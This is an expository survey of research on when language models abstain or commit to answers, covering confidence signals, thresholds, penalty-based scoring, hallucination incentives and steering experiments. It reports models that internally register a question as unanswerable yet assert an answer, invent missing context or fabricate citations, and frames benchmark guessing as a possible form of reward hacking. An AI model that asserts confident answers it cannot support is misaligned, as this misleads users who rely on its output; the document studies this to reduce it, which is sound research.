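# What Shifts a Model from Saying It Cannot Tell to Asserting an Answer

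## What it means for a model to abstain or to commit

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. A vision-language model does the same with an image as part of its input. Some questions put to these models have no answer in either the model's training or the text and image it is given. A model abstains when its response withholds an answer for lack of knowledge or evidence, and commits when its response asserts a substantive answer, right or wrong. Answering a question that the model has no means of answering is unsupported commitment, which includes much of what people call hallucination.

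OpenAI (2025) gave a compact example in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. A user asks for the MD5 hash of the string "gremlin". MD5 is a procedure that turns any text into 32 characters with no visible pattern, so a model that answers without running the procedure has to rely on memory, and in this example the memory is missing. One response admits to being unsure and recommends a dedicated tool. Another begins "I believe it's" and gives the string 5d41402abc4b2a76b9719d911017c592. The last gives the same string with no qualification. That string is in fact the hash of "hello", which is common in programming tutorials, so the wrong responses look like a real memory attached to the wrong word. OpenAI marked both as violations, the unqualified one as the worse of the two. Its general ranking runs from a confident right answer through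 a hedged right answer, no answer and a hedged wrong answer down to a confident wrong one. (The company introduced a successor to this version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, in October 2026.)

Researchers disagree about whether a hedged answer counts as an abstention. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), which presents a test of short factual questions, grades a wrong answer as incorrect however much the model hedges it. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of vision-language models on physics questions about videos, likewise counts a response as an answer if it voices doubt but still picks a direction. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that joins 20 datasets, uses a looser definition, under which communicating uncertainty or caveats can be enough for an abstention. The same response could therefore raise the abstention rate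 in one study but not in another. The strict reading suits the study of commitment better, since the hedged hash in the gremlin example is just as wrong as the unhedged one when a user pastes it into a program. On that reading, the example contains one abstention and two commitments.

### Reasons to abstain

Sometimes the fact exists but the model never learned it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that when the company's staff asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher there, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers can create the same situation by inventing something to ask about. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) replaces the real novel in "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" with an invented one, *Starlight Reverie*, and keeps the rest of the sentence.

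In other cases, the material the user supplied should contain the answer but doesn't. A passage may lack the relevant sentence, or a photograph may be too poor to read. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user sends a blurry picture of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. According to the spec, the model should explain that the label is illegible and ask for the name of the medication. Answering "It looks like ibuprofen" is a violation, and so is a bare "I can't answer that", because it gives the user nothing to act on.

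Some questions are faulty regardless of the evidence available. A question may rest on a false premise, such as one asking for the year of Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize (she won two). It may also omit something the answer depends on. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, an owner whose dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give the dog without stating its weight. Itai and colleagues use a milder case, a question about the release date of *Casino Royale*, a title shared by more than one film. Other questions concern the future or matters nobody has settled, and no further detail from the user would help answer them.

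Kirichenko and colleagues add questions whose answers may have changed since the model's training and questions that depend on personal viewpoint, and they warn that their categories overlap. The distinctions still matter because the possible fixes depend on the type of question. A model with a better memory might know Kalai's birthday, but better memory would not help it determine the dog's weight.

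In a safety refusal, the model declines because someone judges the request harmful, whether or not it could answer. The literature does not always distinguish this from abstention for lack of knowledge or evidence. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" for both, whether the cause lies in the query, the model's knowledge or human values. The responses themselves can also be ambiguous, since "I can't help with that" could belong to either kind. To separate the two, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 matched sets of prompts in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. One template asks how to find a phone number, either for a fictional target, where there is nothing to know, or for a real and sensitive one, where the number may well exist and privacy is the reason to decline. In the six models they examined, the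 internal patterns behind the two kinds of refusal overlapped but remained distinguishable. A count of refusals that ignores the reason therefore mixes two behaviours, and only abstention for lack of knowledge or evidence bears on why a model answers questions whose answers it cannot know.

### Signal, threshold and expression

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, use a two-stage account from research on human and animal decisions to explain when a model abstains or commits to an answer. In the first stage, the model forms an answer together with a confidence signal, an internal estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. In the second, a rule compares the signal with a threshold, and the model abstains if the signal is below it.

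Kumaran and colleagues infer a model's threshold from its behaviour, so nobody needs to have written it into the model as a number. They fit the probability of abstaining as an S-shaped function of confidence and take the threshold to be the confidence level at which the model abstains half the time. The steeper the curve, the more consistently the model abstains below the threshold and answers above it. A developer can also state a threshold in the prompt, as in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), where the scoring makes an answer worthwhile once its chance of being right exceeds the stated level. Kumaran and colleagues present their account as a description of what the system computes and make no claim about which parts of the network do it.

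After that comparison, the model still has to express its preference in words, so an unsupported commitment can arise in three ways. For example, a user might ask for a stranger's birthday. If the model's confidence in September 10 is high although the date is a guess, the signal has failed. If its confidence is appropriately low, near 1 in 365, but training has set the threshold even lower, the threshold is at fault. If the model's internal state favours abstaining but the text gives a date anyway, the failure is in expressing the preference.

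Several studies report that last possibility. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), large reasoning models (models that write out a long chain of working before they answer) internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain explicitly on the unsolvable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues saw such models express doubt in their working and then give a definitive answer, often after inventing the missing context.

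The line between threshold and expression is not always sharp. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge, which covers both. It also reserves the term "unsupported commitment" for cases in which the model shows internal signs that the question is unanswerable. In the broader sense, the term covers any answer to a question that the model cannot answer from what it knows or was given. The broader sense is more useful for comparing studies, since most experiments record only the response, which is not enough to distinguish a bad signal from a low threshold or a failure of expression.

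### From scores to words

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose only three tokens are plausible after some question: "The" (as in "The answer is"), "I" (as in "I don't know") and "Perhaps". If their logits are 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

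Decoding is how the model then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, so the model in the example commits every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same model in the same state begins an abstention in about one run in four. The temperature setting divides the logits before they are converted to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "I" falls to 12%, and at 2 it rises to 31%. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a response that opens with "The answer is" tends to go on to give an answer.

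The logits come from hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network holds at each layer and each position in the text. Qwen3-4B, a small open model that Itai and colleagues studied, has 36 layers, and each hidden state has 2,560 numbers. Researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, to read properties such as answerability from these states. They also add vectors to the states, a method called steering, to see what changes.

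Nguyen and colleagues use the logits to measure a model's preference between committing and abstaining before it has written anything. They take the highest logit among tokens that open an answer and subtract the highest among tokens that open an abstention. A positive margin means a preference to commit, and in the example above the margin is 2 − 1 = 1. Across ten models, the sign of the margin matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases on average. For short factual questions like the ones they used, the scores for the first token therefore usually predict whether the model will commit or abstain.

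### The order of training

Training sets all of these scores, and for most current models it begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across huge amounts of text. OpenAI points out that this text is not labeled true or false, and that some facts follow no pattern a model could use to infer them. A model can learn spelling rules from examples, but birthdays are arbitrary, so a model that has seen a person's birthday once or never can only produce a plausible-looking date.

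Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to behave like an assistant by imitating example responses. Developers can include abstentions among these examples. Wen and colleagues describe researchers who built a dataset by replacing a model's wrong or uncertain responses with "I don't know". Training on this data made the model abstain more. They also cite work in which such training made models decline questions they should have answered.

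Preference training comes next and uses human or automated judgements of which of two responses is better. Often a separate reward model learns to predict these judgements and scores the responses. The most recent addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer is correct and so works best in areas such as mathematics and code. Any of these stages could shift the confidence signal, the threshold or the model's tendency to express doubt. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found no research on abstention during pretraining, the earliest stage.

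### Measuring the boundary

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its actual rate of correct answers. A well-calibrated model that states 75% confidence on a set of questions gets three quarters of them right. To measure confidence, researchers can ask the model for a percentage, read a probability from its logits, or ask the same question 100 times and count how often the same answer comes back. OpenAI found in 2024 that its models consistently overstated their confidence when asked for a percentage.

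AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. The AUROC of a confidence score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC is different from calibration, and a model can do well on either without the other. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence can't help decide when to abstain. A model that reports 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one has an AUROC of 1 but, if it is often wrong, poor calibration. A threshold between those two values would make it abstain on every wrong answer and no right ones, but an instruction to abstain below 75% would have no effect.

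A decent signal does not guarantee a well-placed threshold, either. Nguyen and colleagues' margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81 across ten models and three datasets. But with the threshold at zero, where the models in effect place it, 27% of the unanswerable questions fell on the side of commitment.

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers instead of abstaining. The table gives invented results for two models on 100 questions, half of them unanswerable.

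| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 40 | 40 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | 8 | 2 |
| Answerable, abstained | 2 | 8 |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 5 | 40 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 45 | 10 |
| Coverage | 93% | 52% |
| Accuracy (correct out of all 100) | 40% | 40% |
| False abstention (out of 50 answerable) | 4% | 16% |
| Unsupported commitment (out of 50 unanswerable) | 90% | 20% |

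The two models have the same accuracy, although Model A answers nearly every question and Model B abstains on most of the unanswerable ones. Many papers report abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, which is 10% for A and 80% for B. Recall should be reported with a second metric, because a model that abstains on every question scores 100%. Raising B's threshold would remove some of its ten unsupported commitments but probably also some of its 40 correct answers. Improving both numbers would require a better signal.

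The false-abstention figures in the table are upper limits. Strictly, an abstention is false only if the model would have answered correctly, and when a model abstains on a test, we can't see what it would have answered. Kumaran and colleagues addressed this by asking every question twice, first without the option to abstain and then with it.

Results from real systems also show that accuracy does not distinguish abstentions from wrong answers. On SimpleQA, where every question has an answer but many are obscure, OpenAI reported in 2025 that its older model o4-mini was right on 24% of questions and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on 22%. Accuracy ranks the older model higher, but o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and was wrong on 75%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and was wrong on 26%. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got about 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini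 about 46%.

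## When answering pays more than abstaining

When a score is based on accuracy alone, a wrong answer lowers it no more than an abstention does. If errors are penalized, the better choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for an error. A model whose best answer has probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L if it gives that answer. Abstaining always scores 0, so answering is better only if that expression is above zero.

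The condition simplifies if the penalty is L = t/(1 − t), where 0 ≤ t < 1. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining if p > (1 − p)t/(1 − t). Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. A test designer who wants answers only when they are more than 75% likely to be right should therefore deduct 0.75/0.25 = 3 points per error. The table applies the rule to an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

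| Grading | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only (t = 0) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| t = 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| t = 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |

Right-or-wrong grading is the special case in which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, however small p is. Other papers use the same rule with rescaled scores. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gives 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for an error. These are the scores above multiplied by 1 − t, so the expected score for answering is p − t.

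The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best policy for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that Chow's model assigns one penalty to a misclassification and another to a rejection, and that the system should reject whenever the expected penalty for classifying is higher than the penalty for rejecting. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.25 for a rejection, the system should reject when its chance of error is above 25%, which is the same as the t = 0.75 rule.

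All of this assumes that the model knows p. The scoring rule gives it a reason to abstain when p is low but doesn't help it estimate p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. For example, a model that puts its chance of being right at 90% when it is really 60% will answer at t = 0.75. Its estimate implies an average gain of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points, but it will lose 0.6 points on average.

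### Why true training text still leads to false answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to language models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, released the paper in September 2025 as *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and *Nature* published it under the new title in April 2026. Before discussing scoring, they ask why a model would invent a birthday even if every sentence in its pretraining text were true.

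They compare generating a valid text with a task that looks easier, which is to label a given text as valid or as an error. Half of the examples in this labelling task come from the training text and half are random picks from the plausible errors. Any language model can do the labelling. It computes the probability of generating the text and labels it valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. With |V| for the number of valid texts, the theorem is:

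error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (error rate in labelling) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from the cutoff. An error that the model labels as valid has a probability above 1/|E| of being generated but makes up 1/(2|E|) of the labelling task, so it counts at least twice as much in generation as in labelling. Valid texts that the model labels as errors each have a probability of at most 1/|E|. If there are few of them, they can account for only a little of the probability below the cutoff, and errors account for the rest.

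Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the model labels every date as an error. Its only mistake is on the true date, but that date makes up half of the labelling task, so its labelling error rate is 50%. Since δ is zero here, the theorem's lower bound on the rate of false birthdays is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

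The remaining term, δ, is the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the cutoff and the share of the model's own output that does. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration. It concerns how well the model matches its training text, so it differs from the agreement between confidence and accuracy that matters for abstention. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question about an obscure birthday would make no errors, but its δ would be large if the training text usually gives the date. Later training therefore has to move a pretrained model away from the text it learned to imitate for it to abstain properly.

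To estimate how often a model will be asked about a fact it has never seen, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next observation will be new from the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. They conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, the pretrained model should give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. The full theorem subtracts some corrections, the largest of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. This correction is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion, so the bound is informative only for large collections of text. The result also holds when the training data include many abstentions.

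The argument covers arbitrary facts but leaves out many other cases. Country capitals appear many times in training text, so the bound predicts nothing about them, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear more than once, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

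### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field scores models works against this. They state formally that if a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. At least one answer must have some chance of being right, so giving that answer scores more on average than abstaining. A pure guess at a birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Guessing also scores better than abstaining when a model can search the web but finds nothing.

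"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from four public leaderboards in June 2025. Nine, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam, graded responses as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses to real user requests from 1 to 10. Even there, an abstention might be judged unhelpful and earn 3 or 4, while a fair response containing factual errors could earn 5 or 6. The survey covers only tests featured on leaderboards. HELM, the source of five of the ten, also has tests outside its main leaderboard that accept "unknown" as the right answer.

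*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about four other widely used benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K), but notes that the benefit of guessing depends on the answer format. A random guess on a multiple-choice test has a substantial chance of scoring. When the model has to write a program or a number, guessing helps noticeably only if the model has some idea of the answer.

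### Printing the threshold in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose to fix this by stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the test itself. In OpenAI's 2025 preprint, the suggested instruction begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the points for each outcome. (The preprint misprints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2 instead of 3.) The *Nature* version calls such questions "open rubric" and mostly uses an equivalent scale, on which a correct answer earns 1, an abstention t and an error 0.

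Penalties for wrong answers have a long history in human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT. The proposal adds to this by telling the model the penalty and by applying it to the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on, since separate hallucination tests attract less attention. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the size of the penalty. If the instructions state it, a single model can do well under every penalty by guessing when t is 0 and abstaining more often when t is high.

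Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with four frontier models of the time. They also tested a simple way to reduce false answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Each cell below shows the average score without this check, then with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
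|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column of scores, so a developer who watches that number would reject the check. When the rule is stated, the check helps every model. The small gains in the second column need careful interpretation because abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so the model there picked the better of its two answers instead.

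The starting values in the last two columns give a more informative comparison for the proposal. Just stating a penalty of 1 raised all four scores, and GPT-5's went from 0.05 to 0.18. Stating that there was no penalty reduced caution. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, left 63.2% of the questions unanswered when it saw no rule and 1.5% when told to make its best guess, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. Many of its abstentions therefore depended on a threshold for answering that one sentence could change.

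Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to follow a stated threshold and still guess when none is given. The scale also doesn't account for hedged answers or for the difference between harmless and dangerous errors.

### From an ideal test-taker to a real model

The scoring argument shows what a model should do to get the highest score if it knows p. The four models in Kalai and colleagues' results fell short of this. They usually abstained more as t rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 (t = 0.75 and 0.9) all of them scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

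Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded even less to the stakes. They gave 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in mathematics, medicine and science, and told them they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At that error rate, a model that always answers loses about nine points per question under the highest penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt cannot override training that rewards any answer over none.

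That conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because one sentence changed GPT-5-mini's behavior so much. The kind of question may explain part of the difference, since a model may be worse at detecting its own errors in a worked calculation than in an answer about an obscure vice president. The finding also doesn't undermine the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to state penalties in the tests that developers use to choose between models, since a test that reveals that a model ignores the penalty is working as intended.

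A model could fail such a test because it can't estimate p or because it doesn't compare p with t. To try to separate these failures, Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested Kalai and colleagues' wording on 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of short factual questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less. Naming the option to abstain can thus make models abstain much more often without making them follow the threshold.

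Moon then supplied the probability that the model's answer was correct, along with the answer itself and the rule, and asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. This is not a pure test of whether they can apply a rule, because some of them still gave weight to their own assessment of the answer. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded to the supplied probability (0.46 and 0.31), but their abstention on their own answers still moved by only about three points as t rose.

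Estimates of p were often better than the models' decisions about whether to answer. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and had an outside program compare the result with t. At t = 0.5, this procedure answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, while the models with the abstention line answered 7%. It performed poorly when the conversion came from a different set of questions. Tuned on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA at t = 0.75, it scored below a policy of always abstaining. These models therefore have some usable information about p, but they hardly apply the threshold to it, and the information does not transfer reliably to new material. The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' test applied the threshold better.

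### Is the architecture to blame?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) raise a more fundamental objection. They argue that the scoring account wrongly assumes language models have access to uncertainty. In their view, a transformer (the network design behind these models) must always produce a continuation, so it never chooses between answering and withholding. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not knowledge of the world, and even "I don't know" is just another learned pattern. To support this, they built a system that checks each claim against an external store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the check fails. They report that this eliminated false answers.

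The point about continuations fails because "I don't know" is itself a continuation, and training or a prompt can make it more likely. Their point about probabilities has more force, but a signal can be useful without amounting to knowledge. A weather forecaster can be well calibrated by relying on how often it rained in the past. The margin that Nguyen and colleagues read from the logits separated answerable from unanswerable questions far better than chance, and Moon's converted estimates were useful on familiar kinds of question. The external checker shows that outside facts are sufficient to prevent errors within the store's coverage, but not that they are necessary. The preprint gives a simple counterexample to inevitability: a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov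 are still right that rewarding abstention can't by itself create the information a model needs to abstain on the right questions.

### Do benchmarks shape training?

The argument also requires a mechanism linking leaderboards to the model's behaviour. OpenAI's own summary says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but set the wrong incentives. Kalai and colleagues describe a process of selection, in which developers choose data, architectures and training methods partly by benchmark score. A method that makes a model more careful but less accurate, such as their consistency check, therefore tends to be passed over. This is plausible, but they do not measure how strong the effect is. GPT-5-mini's high abstention rate also shows that a developer can release a cautious model while leaderboards still reward guessing.

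Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for the effect of incentives in 12 versions of open models from before and after the later stages of training. The 900 questions covered well-known works, obscure but real works, and nonexistent works. If models invent references only because they cannot recall real ones, they should do so about equally for obscure and nonexistent works. If training rewards invention, its effect should be larger where the incentive to invent is stronger.

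Later training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%, but the increase was not concentrated in the way Naboulsi had predicted. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in the trained models but not in the three original pretrained ones. This fits the incentive account, but the trained models may simply have learned to follow instructions and supplied what the user asked for. Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward responsible would require an experiment that changes it during training. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with logic puzzles, where a penalty for errors cut wrong answers from 15% to below 2%. Their result shows that a training reward can make a model abstain, but not how much of the guessing in released models comes from developers' pursuit of benchmark scores.

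## Experiments on whether a model's confidence decides if it answers

A penalty for errors can improve a model's choices only if the model has some estimate of its chance of being right and that estimate affects what it does. Evidence that models have such an estimate came before evidence that they act on it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when these were suitably formatted. For open questions, they had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was correct, or P(True). These estimates improved when they first showed the model several of its own attempts. They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without reference to any particular answer. These predictions partly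 generalised to new tasks but were less well calibrated there. Moon found a similar problem four years later when moving converted estimates from one set of trivia questions to another.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested whether models act on their confidence, without relying on self-reports. It used a design borrowed from animal studies that let the animal opt out of a trial. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's score by either answering a hard question or passing it to a teammate whose record it has seen. Many recent models were more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong in an earlier test, but the link was weak. Across 17 models and four question sets, the partial correlation between delegating and earlier errors never exceeded 0.3 after allowing for topic, question length and similar cues. Correctness is a noisy stand-in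 for confidence, and when Ackerman used the spread of the model's answer probabilities instead, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, which would hide some of the influence of confidence.

### Offering a way out

Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran the most detailed test of this link, in four phases, on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Phase 1 measured the models' confidence on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each rewritten with four choices and no option to abstain. For a question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the choices were Sugeno (the correct answer), Linus Pauling, "Golden Gate" and a plausible wrong name. The model replied with only the number of its choice, and the researchers took the probability it gave that number as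 its confidence.

Raw probabilities were far too extreme, so Kumaran and colleagues divided the logits by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on 1,000 other questions. The constant was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek. The division changes the confidence scores but not the ranking of the answers.

Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy when answering rose from 63.7% to 69.1%, a small gain for so many unanswered questions. The model got 637 questions right in Phase 1 and 300 in Phase 2. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, about 337 of its 566 abstentions, or 60%, were on questions it had answered correctly in Phase 1.

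Confidence from Phase 1 still predicted these abstentions better than the other measures tested: the question's difficulty (GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with the options shuffled), how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and a numerical summary of the question's wording. On a common scale, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other measure.

Confidence was a better predictor than the weak alternatives, but it doesn't fully explain whether GPT-4o answered. Its pseudo-R² was only 0.106, on a scale where 0 means a predictor adds nothing and 1 means it is perfect. GPT-4o could also have made better use of its own probabilities, which separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 on these questions. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, answering only the 43.4% of questions with the highest confidence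 would have given an accuracy of about 82%, well above the actual 69.1%.

### The implicit threshold

Kumaran and colleagues described the decision with a logistic curve:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((c − T)/s))

Here c is the model's confidence, T is its threshold, and s is how gradually the model shifts from abstaining to answering as its confidence rises. The reported values for GPT-4o are T = 77% and s = 20 percentage points. At 57% confidence the exponent is (57 − 77)/20 = −1, so the model abstains about 73% of the time. At 97% confidence the exponent is 1, and it abstains about 27% of the time.

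| Model | Accuracy without abstaining | Abstention rate | Accuracy when answering | Threshold | Softness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% | 20 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% | 18 points |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% | 18 points |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% | 22 points |

The fourth column is the share of right answers divided by the share of all answers given. The models differ far more in their thresholds than in their accuracy. Gemma is the least accurate but has by far the lowest threshold, whereas a shared penalty for errors would favour a higher threshold for a less accurate model.

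GPT-4o's threshold is less certain than the others. The published coefficients for the other three models reproduce the thresholds in the table, but GPT-4o's fit on confidence alone has an intercept of 2.746 and a slope of −4.871, which gives a threshold of 2.746/4.871, or 56%. Kumaran and colleagues took 77% from a fit that also includes difficulty, but difficulty matters so little that including it shouldn't move the threshold by 20 points. With a 56% threshold, the model would abstain about 49% of the time at 57% confidence, instead of 73%.

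Kumaran and colleagues also measured all these thresholds with a single prompt. In it, they warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although all of them did, and added that "It's better to be safe than sorry." A model could therefore choose the fifth option because it judged every other option wrong, rather than because it didn't know which was right. Even with this encouragement to abstain, a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, did so on only 4% of questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. With only forty abstentions, the fit would have been imprecise. But Llama was the model most inclined to answer, and leaving it out means that the finding about "all models" covers only models that abstain fairly often.

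### Steering Gemma

Confidence and abstention could be correlated because something else affects both, so in Phase 3 Kumaran and colleagues intervened in Gemma's hidden states. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly favoured a real option over abstaining and 25 on which it favoured one only slightly, all answered correctly. They subtracted the second group's average hidden state from the first's to get a "high-confidence" vector, and reversed it to get a "low-confidence" one. They then added a small multiple of one vector or the other at a single layer while Gemma processed 500 other questions.

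Steering had the largest effect in the middle of the network, around layer 31. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest low-confidence steering, 28.2% with no steering, and 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence steering. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. Steering changed how often Gemma answered without making it much better at choosing which questions to answer.

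The vector could have worked by changing Gemma's confidence or by changing the rule that turns confidence into a decision. Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect came from each. They measured the change in confidence by how far steering raised the probability of the best real option relative to that of abstaining. To measure the change in the rule, they fitted curves of abstention against confidence with and without steering, then compared the curves at the same confidence.

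Each route's contribution is the product of two numbers. For the confidence route, one unit of steering shifted relative confidence by about 0.11, and each unit of that shift lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of about 0.55, or 67% of the total effect of 0.82. The changed rule accounted for 26%. A direct effect of 0.32 remained outside both routes. The parts don't add up exactly to the total because the curve is not a straight line. Controlling for question difficulty raised the confidence route's share slightly, to 71%.

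The experiment shows that a direction in the hidden states controls abstention. It is less clear whether that direction represents confidence in the answer, because both the vector and the first mediator include the probability of the abstain option. Gemma always picked the option with the highest probability, so the gap between its best real option and the abstain option is nearly equivalent to its decision whether to answer. A mediator that close to the outcome will account for most of any effect. A cleaner test would build the vector from questions asked before abstaining was possible.

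### Instructing the threshold

Phase 4 tested the rule directly. The prompt told the model to estimate its chance of being right without writing the number down, and to answer only if the estimate was above T%. Otherwise, it was to choose option 5, which now meant asking an oracle model for advice. T ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

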